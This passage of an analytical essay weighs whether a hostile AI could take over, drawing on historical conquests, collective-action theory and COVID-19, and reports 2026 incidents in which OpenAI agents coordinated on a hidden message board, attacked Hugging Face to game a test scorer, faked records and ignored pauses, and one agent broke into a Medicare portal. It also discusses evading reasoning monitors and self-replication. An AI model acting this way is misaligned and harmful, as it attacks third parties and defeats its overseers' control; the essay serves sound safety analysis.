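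Some regional lords resisted. After attacks on foreigners, British ships bombarded the Satsuma domain's capital in 1863, and a Western fleet attacked the Choshu domain's coastal guns in 1864. Both domains then bought Western weapons and led the revolt that overthrew the government in 1868. The new leaders abolished the domains, introduced conscription, hired foreign engineers and teachers, and sent many of their most senior members on a long tour of America and Europe. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

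The gap between Japanese and Western technology in 1853 was arguably about as large as the one between the Aztecs and the Spaniards, yet Japan wasn't conquered. One explanation, in the spirit of Kokotajlo's essay, is that Japan's leaders weren't at a disadvantage in experience and strategy. They read Dutch books and knew that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War of 1839–42. The Inca emperor Atahualpa had no comparable warning about the Spaniards.

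But no Western power made a serious attempt to conquer Japan. The foreigners mainly wanted trade and safe harbours, they were wary of one another, and the Americans were soon fighting a civil war. Japan's success shows how much a determined society can learn in a few decades of relative peace, but not whether Japan would have survived an invasion in 1853. Its civil war in 1868 might have given an invader a good opportunity.

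Several industrial countries were also willing to sell Japan ships and train its officers. But imitation didn't always work. The rulers of Mysore in southern India tried to build a powerful navy and still lost to the East India Company in 1799. Sharman, a political scientist who studies European expansion, thinks non-Western powers often did better by using irregular tactics than by copying European armies.

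### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Pimpale considers this period a close analogue of being first to develop superintelligence, and extends it to the mid-1950s because the Soviet Union at first had no practical way to deliver its bombs to America. Both sides knew the American advantage was temporary. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a "preventive war" before it ended. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, said of such a war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The idea never got past a strategy exercise.

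Moral objections were only part of the reason the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs. Americans had just fought a world war and wanted their soldiers home, and American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb several years later than it came. An attack might also have failed. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, but that this alone wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could still have advanced quickly into Western Europe.

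The threat of the bomb didn't give the United States general control over Soviet behaviour either. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, and the Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost a year. The bomb didn't prevent the blockade, though it may have deterred a Soviet attack on the aircraft.

The United States probably couldn't have dominated the world with its few early bombs. In the late 1940s it lacked both the ability and the political will that Pimpale's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires. By the early 1950s it had hundreds more bombs and could have done far greater damage, but it would have needed inspectors or soldiers across an enormous country to prevent the Soviet Union from rebuilding.

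A hostile AI might not share the Americans' restraint. One participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book imagined an attack with a 50 per cent chance of bringing world domination and a 50 per cent chance of destruction. The participant thought the United States would probably have refused the gamble, but an AI with enormous ambitions and no aversion to risk might accept it. Katja Grace, however, argued that even if the country could have dominated the world, the small group that controlled the bomb would have found it hard to do so for itself, because it would still have needed pilots and factory workers who were willing to keep obeying.

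### Humans and other apes

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends largely on what people do with the forests they live in. A common argument is that humans gained this power by being more intelligent, and that a more intelligent AI could gain similar power over humans. Critics such as Grace reply that accumulated culture matters more, meaning the inherited tools, farming methods and political institutions that no individual could invent alone.

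Some experimental evidence supports the critics' view. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving objects, such as finding a hidden reward or using a tool. They did far better on social problems, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a pointing finger. At that age, the children's most obvious advantage was in learning from others.

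Other historical cases support a similar conclusion. Most of the growth in human power happened without a comparable change in the brain. People have had brains of roughly modern size for most of the past 300,000 years, but began farming only about 12,000 years ago and built steam engines far more recently. Intelligence alone doesn't even guarantee survival. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people knew how to live.

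However, culture needs a brain that can acquire it. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none has learned to talk as a child does. Intelligence and culture both seem necessary, which leaves open what happens when the less capable side already has culture.

Unlike apes facing humans, humans facing an AI can learn from its inventions, keep records of its behaviour and plan together across generations. If the ability to accumulate knowledge gave us our decisive advantage over chimpanzees, an AI with the same ability wouldn't automatically have as large an advantage over us. It might still gain a large one by absorbing more of our culture than any person could, and by adding to it faster. The comparison with apes shows that a group can dominate a weaker one without hating it or declaring war on it, but we can't infer from it how large a lead an AI would need to overpower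 humans.

### Comparing the cases

The table puts the five cases beside the conquistadors. Its entries are rough judgements, and some of them combine long and varied histories.

| Case | Gap in technique | Unity of the defenders | Local allies | Attacker's dependence on the defeated | Time the defenders had to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquistadors | Large in the Americas, small on land in Asia | Low | Many | High, for labour, food and taxes | A few years in the Americas, decades in Asia |
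| Bengal in 1757 | Moderate, mainly in training and gunnery | Low | Bankers and senior commanders | High, for taxes and soldiers | About a year from the attack on Calcutta |
| Mapuche | Large, then narrower | Moderate, with shared war leaders | Some Mapuche groups | High, for labour and food | About fifty years |
| Japan after 1853 | Large | Low until 1868, then higher | Few | Low, since foreigners mainly wanted trade | Several decades |
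| American monopoly | One new weapon, in small numbers | High within the Soviet Union | Many abroad, few in the Soviet Union | Low for bombing, high for occupation | Four years |
| Humans and apes | Enormous | Very low | None | Almost none | Thousands of generations, to little effect |

A large gap in technique didn't bring lasting conquest in Chile, while a moderate one was enough in Bengal. In the wars with a quick conquest, the attackers had valuable local help and the defenders had little time to learn. This suggests that allies and time are important, but the pattern may be misleading because people also join an attacker that already seems to be winning. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, especially when the cases were chosen to illustrate those factors.

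### The expeditions people forget

Famous conquests are poor evidence of how often conquest succeeds. A Macmillan history textbook lists several Spanish expeditions to North America that found no second Aztec empire. Calusa warriors killed Juan Ponce de León in Florida, and sickness and local attacks destroyed Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón's settlement in Georgia. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with 400 people, of whom only four survived, according to Macmillan's *Brutal Journey*. Hernando de Soto followed in 1539 with more than 600 men, according to the textbook. He died on the journey, and about half of his men got back to Mexico. The Spaniards concluded that there were no more empires like those in Mexico and Peru.

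De Soto had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa, so he didn't lack experience. His failure suggests that the conquistadors' methods depended heavily on what they found, including a rich empire with a ruler they could seize.

The East India Company's record also looks different when its defeats are included. In the late 1680s, it started a conflict with the Mughal empire by seizing ships. A Mughal commander, Sidi Yakut, invaded its settlement at Bombay with about 14,000 men and besieged the castle for more than a year. ThePrint recounts that the war ended in 1690 when the English made a humiliating submission and paid a large sum. It also quotes research on how the siege later disappeared from histories of the Company, which the Company's leaders had encouraged by playing the disaster down in London.

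Selective records can make small forces look much more successful than they were. Suppose small forces attempt 100 conquests and 10 succeed. If later writers record nine of the successes but only six of the 90 failures, readers will know of 15 attempts, nine of them successful. The success rate will appear to be 60 per cent, when it was 10 per cent.

To get a fair sample, researchers would need to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome. They might include every recorded expedition between 1400 and 1900 in which fewer than 5,000 people tried to take control of a society at least a hundred times larger. The sample would include expeditions that turned back early, and it wouldn't treat expeditions that shared leaders and methods as fully independent. Researchers would also need a separate list of strong powers that chose not to attack, or they would miss cases such as the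 United States during its nuclear monopoly.

A fair comparison would also require deciding in advance when to judge the result. According to Times Higher Education's article on Sharman's book, the story of European expansion looks very different if it ends in 1939 than if it continues to 2019, after the empires had fallen apart. MacDonald's book partly meets the standard of a fair comparison because it includes failures as well as successes, but its main cases are all British except for the American occupation of Iraq.

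Forgotten cases can also bias the record the other way. The Mapuche and the Japanese are famous partly because so many other peoples lost their independence, and many small societies left no written account of how they were conquered. A better sample of cases might therefore make conquest look either easier or harder.

Even a low success rate wouldn't be very reassuring if there were many attempts. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, there would be about an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeded. But attempts by AIs might not be independent, because a failed one would warn people and could help them stop the next.

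### How AI differs from past conquerors

Human conquerors needed the people they defeated. Clive's successors wanted taxes and soldiers, and the conquistadors wanted labour. This gave the defeated some bargaining power and their rulers a reason to keep them alive. If an AI needed human workers, people would have the same protection, and perhaps the power to stop it by refusing to work. If it didn't need them, they would be worse off than most conquered peoples.

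An AI that could copy itself and improve during the conflict would have a major advantage that the conquerors in these cases lacked. Spanish reinforcements took months to cross the Atlantic, and Spanish weapons in Chile changed slowly during the fifty years the Mapuche took to learn how to defeat them. If defenders start five years behind and make two years of progress every year, they catch up in five years with an attacker that progresses at the normal rate, but fall further behind one that makes three years of progress every year. People can copy useful AI systems too, so the balance depends partly on who controls the computers.

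An AI's starting position helps both sides. Cortés arrived with his own ships and weapons, whereas an AI would begin on machines that people own and could inspect or disconnect. That favours people if they notice the danger early. But, as Karnofsky pointed out, the AI might already be inside the institutions that defend them. Clive had to win over Mir Jafar, a commander in the Nawab's army, but an AI could already hold a position like his.

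People can also study AI before any conflict starts, by running the same system through thousands of situations and comparing its behaviour, although a deceptive system might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Moctezuma never had that chance with the Spaniards. Lautaro learned about Spanish horses by looking after them for years, and people who build and maintain AI systems can learn about those systems in a similar way.

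Finally, the defenders could use AI too. This might let them catch up much faster than Japan did, especially if their systems were almost as capable as the hostile one. But Japan got its ships from countries that were competing for its business and had no common plan to conquer it. If every capable AI came from a few similar training processes, people might have trouble finding one that was strong enough to help and reliably on their side.

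## Could people recognise the threat and act together in time?

Before people can use any defence against a hostile AI, including AI systems on humanity's side, someone has to detect that something is wrong, trace it to the AI and convince others that the threat is real. Governments and companies then have to decide who will bear the cost of a response, and carry it out. How much of its resources humanity mobilises depends on how many of these steps people complete, and how quickly.

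If people had a four in five chance of completing each of the five steps in time, they would have only about a one in three chance of completing them all. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a response can sometimes skip steps. A company that finds an intruder in its network can lock it out without knowing who sent it. But this protects only that company, and the intruder can try another.

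### Why a shared danger may not bring a shared response

The early signs of a hostile AI might look like ordinary faults, fraud or hacking. An AI that attacked through stolen accounts could be mistaken for a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, and it would benefit if two governments blamed each other.

Even people who suspected the AI might not be able to persuade their colleagues. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, considers a company whose AI secretly works against people. He was answering Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who thinks such scenarios underrate people's defences. Kokotajlo expects that the employees couldn't tell an evil AI from one that behaved reasonably but not quite as they would like. Some would decide that it was evil, but too few to change the company's course. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied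 that it matters how many people are convinced. He thought OpenAI would give way to pressure from the American government and most of civil society, but not from a few charities.

It is hard to know in advance how many people would speak up. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), a study of the revolutions of 1989, the economist Timur Kuran argues that people hide their opinions when speaking is dangerous, and that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must protest first. Imagine ten officials who privately want to shut down an AI that their government relies on. One would say so even if nobody else did. Two would speak once two others had, and six more would need three, four, five, six, seven and eight others respectively. The last would never speak. At first, only one official speaks. If one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one, nine of the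 ten end up speaking.

An observer would see almost no difference between these two groups beforehand. Kuran cites a survey in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. So public calm about an AI is poor evidence that people would tolerate it for long. But an AI that could read the officials' private messages might know their thresholds better than they did, and might need to reassure only one of them.

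People who agree openly may still leave the work to others. The economist Mancur Olson explains why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Someone who contributes to a shared benefit pays the whole cost but receives only part of the gain. Suppose each of 100 countries could spend $1 billion on inspecting its data centres, and each country's inspections would spare the world $20 billion in expected losses, spread evenly. Each country would gain only $0.2 billion from its own inspections, so none would pay for them out of self-interest, although all would be much better off if every country did.

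A country that expected a tenth of the benefit would get back $2 billion, so it would pay for its own inspections. Olson concluded that the largest members of a group often carry more than their share of the cost. The United States and China may be large enough to do this with AI, but they would also lose the most by slowing their own industries. Free riding should matter less once the danger is obvious, since a country that expects to be destroyed has reason to act whatever others do. It matters most earlier, when action would be cheaper and the danger is still in doubt.

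People who are willing to act also have to do so at about the same time. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose the information desk at Grand Central Station at noon. He called such conspicuous choices focal points. A nuclear test is similarly conspicuous, and governments can agree in advance how to respond to one. But AI abilities grow gradually, and one more hacking incident looks much like the last, so each government may wait for a clearer sign.

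### How people responded to COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the same steps against a threat that could copy itself. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, privately warned colleagues about a dangerous new illness, and the police reprimanded him four days later. Detection was otherwise fairly quick once doctors noticed the cluster of cases. The city's health authorities announced the cluster on 31 December, and scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. But Chinese officials didn't confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. They locked down Wuhan three days later.

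On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid-19 an international emergency, its highest formal alarm, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. Many governments did little in the following weeks. On 11 March, when the WHO had counted 118,000 cases in 114 countries, its director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, and within about two weeks much of Europe was under lockdown. The word had no legal force, but governments seem to have treated it as a shared signal to act, which they had not done with the formal alarm. Rising deaths in Italy were surely part of the reason. In some early outbreaks cases doubled every three days, so a ten-day delay meant about ten times as many cases.

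Taiwan, which had suffered badly from the related disease SARS in 2003, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It recorded only seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. Other governments had much the same information by late January, so knowledge alone doesn't explain Taiwan's low death toll.

Countries also quarrelled over who should bear the burden of the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany and France restricted exports of protective equipment in early March 2020, while Italy was asking for help. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about half that number. The WHO estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal years.

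The Covid-19 vaccines themselves were a success. Britain approved the first fully tested one on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A few companies and governments could do the work for everyone else, so it didn't require worldwide agreement, even about where the virus had come from. A defence against AI that a few capable groups could build and share might succeed in the same way.

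However, people had those eleven months because most infected people survived, and power stations, hospitals and governments kept working. The virus also couldn't read about the vaccine programme and sabotage it. A hostile AI might use the time people spent arguing to improve its position.

### Could AIs act together?

AIs that wanted to take over would have coordination problems of their own. Many people hope that AIs will keep one another in check, since different companies and governments will have their own AIs and no single AI will be strong enough to bring down civilisation. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power fails if the AIs share an interest in defeating people and are willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, however many companies had built them.

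He also doubts that early warning signs would be enough. He says would-be rebels mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks, then start fighting quickly when they see a chance to succeed together. This resembles Kuran's account of revolutions, with AIs behaving well until enough others rebel.

The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, describes how AIs might learn to act collectively:

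1. They would start with small joint actions, such as strikes at companies that employ them.
2. They would pool resources for something that benefits them all, such as research on improving AI.
3. They would adopt rules, perhaps online votes, for turning many preferences into one decision.
4. They would pay for police forces to protect them, and eventually collect taxes under threat of force.

Very large companies run by AIs might serve the same purpose as a government. Goldstein adds that AIs could fight without a government. Loosely organised groups of them could wage a guerrilla war inside a country with weak political institutions, and might found an AI state if they won.

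Most of Goldstein's route would be hard to miss. People would notice a strike by AI workers, and would certainly notice an AI police force, so they would have years of warning unless they had decided to allow it. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario skip these stages and wait in secret, but they then have to trust partners they have never worked with. Olson's problem could arise among them too, because an AI that shares a discovery with all the others spends its own resources on research that its rivals can use. Copies of one AI would avoid this if they all wanted the same outcome, but not if each wanted to succeed at its own task.

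AIs with different goals might also prefer human partners. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Finnveden thought that several hostile superintelligences would probably join forces to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. A commenter called GideonF wasn't sure, because if three such AIs won together, each might get a third of the universe's resources, whereas one of them might do better by helping people defeat the other two in return for 80 per cent.

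Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, objected that people couldn't enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, or even check that it was genuine, and that it would betray them once they were no longer useful. This objection is strong against relying on a vastly superior ally, but weaker for AIs near the human level, which people could still inspect and replace. AIs might also doubt one another's promises, but the commenter abramdemski pointed out that rival companies train their AIs with similar methods and data. Similar systems might predict one another more easily.

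### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI cooperated on a scale that surprised their investigators. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were all meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

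The agents had found a general way to cheat on their test, but believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they were mistaken about the scorer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents ended their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer would react, although by Olson's reasoning each should have left the risky work to others. Cotra (2026), one of the three outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents "didn't free ride" and often helped one another without any benefit to their own tasks. OpenAI suspects that this habit came from training agents to work in teams. If so, a developer can produce this kind of cooperation by accident while trying to make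 its agents useful.

The agents also recruited quickly, with over 50 posting within a few hours of the first message. One agent hesitated because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not part of its task, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent with a larger budget than most handed out hundreds of assignments.

Their cooperation had limits. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part because the attack was unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Three agents quoted in *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer based on METR's findings, considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 tried. An AI that leaves a plot without reporting it is much less useful to people than one that reports it.

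The figure of 700 in 1,200 comes from an unrepresentative group, so it doesn't imply that more than half of all AIs would join an attack. OpenAI had launched at least ten times as many agents as ever used the board, and most of those that found it were already looking for a way to cheat. Nearly all of the activity came from copies of one internal model, working on similar tasks. The incident is good evidence that near-copies with a common problem can organise themselves within days, but much weaker evidence about AIs from rival companies with conflicting goals.

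People at OpenAI took longer to understand what was happening than the agents took to organise. An internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the board, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't realise the agents had been using it to communicate. The tests resumed, and the agents set up a new board on 8 July.

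The main attack began on 11 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. OpenAI investigated only after a security alert on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the link after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made the link on 20 July and announced it the next day.

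OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day it recognised the danger. The company itself owned the computers, had the authority to switch the tests off and bore most of the cost, so it didn't have to persuade many governments first. The incident tested people's ability to detect and trace an attack, but hardly tested their ability to agree on a response.

### The Medicare portal

A smaller incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent obtained both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

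Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an address for tips from the public. Staff read the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the prime minister's announcement on the 24th. The table uses Australian dates for this incident.

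| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or break-in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI didn't tell anyone in the government until 83 days after the break-in, and the announcement came 14 days after that. Services Australia apparently learned of the break-in from OpenAI, whereas Hugging Face detected its intruder itself. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal records, and officials rated the impact as low, which may explain some of the delay. But an agency that relies on an AI company to report break-ins by the company's own AI can't respond until the company reports them.

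### What institutions did next

OpenAI paused one kind of training for the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI also paused other training and tool use for its most capable models in late September, after an agent got round its internet controls. OpenAI now expects staff to stop the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

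OpenAI lost time during these pauses while its competitors could keep working. Under Olson's theory, companies will try to avoid this. But OpenAI had its own reasons to act, including damage to its internal systems and a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. A competitor that hadn't suffered an incident would have less reason to stop.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Using outside evaluators is probably the easiest of the three measures, since a company can do it without waiting for its rivals. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a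 model over safety concerns, implied that the industry as a whole needn't slow down.

The American government chose voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit describes the accord as legally unenforceable. Members of Congress have proposed stricter measures, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which thezvi discusses in *AI #179 Part 2*. Reuters reported that a few days before the accord, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. If an AI attacked one country from servers in the other, the channel could help officials establish quickly that neither government had ordered the attack, provided they believed each other.

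Australia promised to go further. In November its government committed to a regulator and compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by AI, with legislation to follow in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a reporting law. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations behind the plan only ask officials to consider reporting duties, and set no start date. Five months after the break-in, AI companies could still choose whether to report such incidents to the Australian government.

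### When the AIs are hiding

OpenAI took eight days to notice an attack by agents that weren't trying hard to hide. Greenblatt (2026), another of the outside investigators, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did try to falsify records of their own actions, but mainly to fool the automatic scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked commands, all in small and obvious tests. Cotra points out that a person checking the agents' work might read the same records.

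The investigators found no successful changes to past records, but their evidence ended on 13 July. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, and Axios reports that the agents could read credentials for the company's security monitoring. A hostile AI with that access might have tried to disable the monitoring.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitoring with hindsight from this incident. The method also depends on agents writing down their plans, as these did openly, and agents that knew about the monitoring and wanted to avoid it might not do so.

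Cotra feels that the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the misbehaviour known six months earlier, and she isn't sure there will be another warning in time. This is a personal impression, and it is hard to say what half of a takeover would be. The agents showed that they could organise, recruit and break into a well-known company. They also gained control of computers outside OpenAI, and one of their break-ins gave them a base for later attacks. But they were trying to pass a test, and to take over they would have had to keep running after people discovered them and began switching them off.

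Secrecy would also make it harder for AIs to organise. Agents found the message board easily because it was in a place many of them used, but people could find it there too. A hidden channel would be safer but would attract recruits more slowly, and each new recruit might report the plan. None of about 1,200 agents is known to have reported it. If their decisions were independent, that would be consistent with a true reporting rate between zero and about one in 400. At one in 400, a plot involving a million agents would produce about 2,500 warnings. But copies of one model don't decide independently, and if the model never reports its peers, a million copies would produce no warnings.

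## Does AI need people, and do people need AI?

Even a million AIs that kept a plot secret would be relying on people to power, cool and repair the chips they run on. People also hand more of their work to AI every year, and some of it will be hard to take back. In a conflict, much would depend on which side could manage longer without the other.

### What keeps a data centre running

AI's most urgent need is electricity. Grid operators match supply to demand every second, while other workers run the power stations, deliver their fuel and repair the lines after storms. When the grid fails, a data centre switches to batteries and then to diesel generators, which usually have enough fuel on site for a day or two before someone has to deliver more by tanker.

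Cooling is almost as urgent, because tightly packed chips can overheat within minutes if the pumps stop. Technicians service the pumps and chillers and replace failed servers and cables. Software can move work off a broken server but can't install a replacement. If, for illustration, a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59 per cent would still work after five years. A neglected data centre would therefore probably lose its power or cooling long before it ran out of working chips.

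Making new chips takes far more people. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that to keep growing, AIs would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and construct buildings and power sources for the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. The ships, aircraft and lorries that connect these places also need crews, mechanics and fuel.

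### Can software take over while people do this work?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this dependence makes a quick takeover implausible. In an essay on his site, Understanding AI, he wrote that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. A rogue AI would begin without workers, infrastructure or natural resources, and it would soon stop running if it killed the people who maintained its computers.

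One of Lee's readers replied that an AI could earn money in remote jobs, as people already do, and use it to hire workers in cities it never visits. It could also break into someone's email and blackmail them. Lee asked in response how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would build an army. In most developed countries a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. A deserted island would need a port and an airport before it could have a factory. Small secret workshops could produce rifles but not the heavy weapons that a world war requires.

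This argument works well against an AI that has to build its own army, but less well against one that people have already put inside an existing army. Lee accepts that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned against us. He recommends keeping it away from weapons and key infrastructure, so his reassurance holds only if governments and companies follow that advice.

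People could also help an AI without knowing it. Another reader pointed out that workers in an Amazon warehouse already pick and pack whatever items the computer lists, and wouldn't notice if a hostile AI were choosing the parcels. Lee doubted that anyone could take over the world with misdirected parcels and toy drones.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that some people might knowingly help AIs take over. The AIs could honestly promise to treat these helpers better afterward, much as conquerors have won over local allies. Because the helpers would legally own the AIs' property, the authorities might be slow to see the danger. By the time they did, the AIs' site might have enough weapons and allies to make attacking it unattractive, as many small countries do now.

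### Getting help, and surviving without it

There is some evidence that AI is good at getting people to do things. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This is stronger evidence than an opinion survey because donating is an action. But donating is also legal and quick, whereas a person who hides servers for a hostile AI has to break the law and keep the secret for months. An AI that approached thousands of people might find a few who would do it, but anyone who refused could warn others.

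AISI has also studied whether AIs could spread without help. Its *RepliBench* (2025) divides self-replication into four parts: getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights (the numbers that define it), installing a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In 15 of those families, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent cloud computers and steal weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that many providers require and to set up copies that would keep running.

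By the end of 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. It cautioned that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because the tests were simplified. A model also has to complete all the parts in one attempt. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of four parts, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. Models have become much better at breaking into networks since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

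Even an AI that could copy itself perfectly would depend on people to power and maintain its computers, as a computer virus does. Spreading copies could make that support harder to withdraw, though. People can cut the power to a building full of hostile copies, but copies hidden in hospital and bank computers would keep running for as long as people needed those computers.

### Self-sufficiency as a milestone

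Cotra proposes self-sufficiency as a stricter test than self-replication. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This depends on how the AIs are deployed as well as what they can do. AIs capable of running every power station would still fail if people had kept those jobs. In January 2026, Cotra thought AIs might become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

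In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI might become self-sufficient. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance of it never happening at 10 or 20 per cent.

Companies make thousands of humanoid robots a year. The Chinese firm Unitree alone shipped more than 5,000 in 2025. But Cotra and Lee agree that the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, in which case better AI could quickly make many existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware is a problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heals when cut, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two before its battery dies and need repairs after a few days. Lee became cautious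 after expecting the company Starship's sidewalk delivery robots to spread everywhere soon. Six years later they hadn't, although he thinks they needed no major breakthrough in hardware.

If factories made 10,000 capable humanoids this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made 100 million after about 14 years, or after about nine if output tripled each year. If each robot broke after a week and nobody repaired it, factories would have to make about 5 billion a year to keep 100 million working, and reaching that output would take about 20 years of doubling. Lee therefore watches repair costs as closely as production.

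Lee also doubts that AIs would know everything they needed to. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he says other people might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge about each machine is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on these jobs, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects AIs to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Her forecast doesn't depend entirely on robots, because a superintelligence might develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee thinks developing them could take decades.

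AIs could need far fewer people long before they could do without people entirely. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AIs, and Lee agrees. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled workers might one day be enough, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from an AI through earpieces. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo describes a similar stage in which superintelligences coach unskilled builders by phone. Lee thinks an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, but that it would need far more than a thousand workers, because a mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site even if robots did 99 per cent of the work there.

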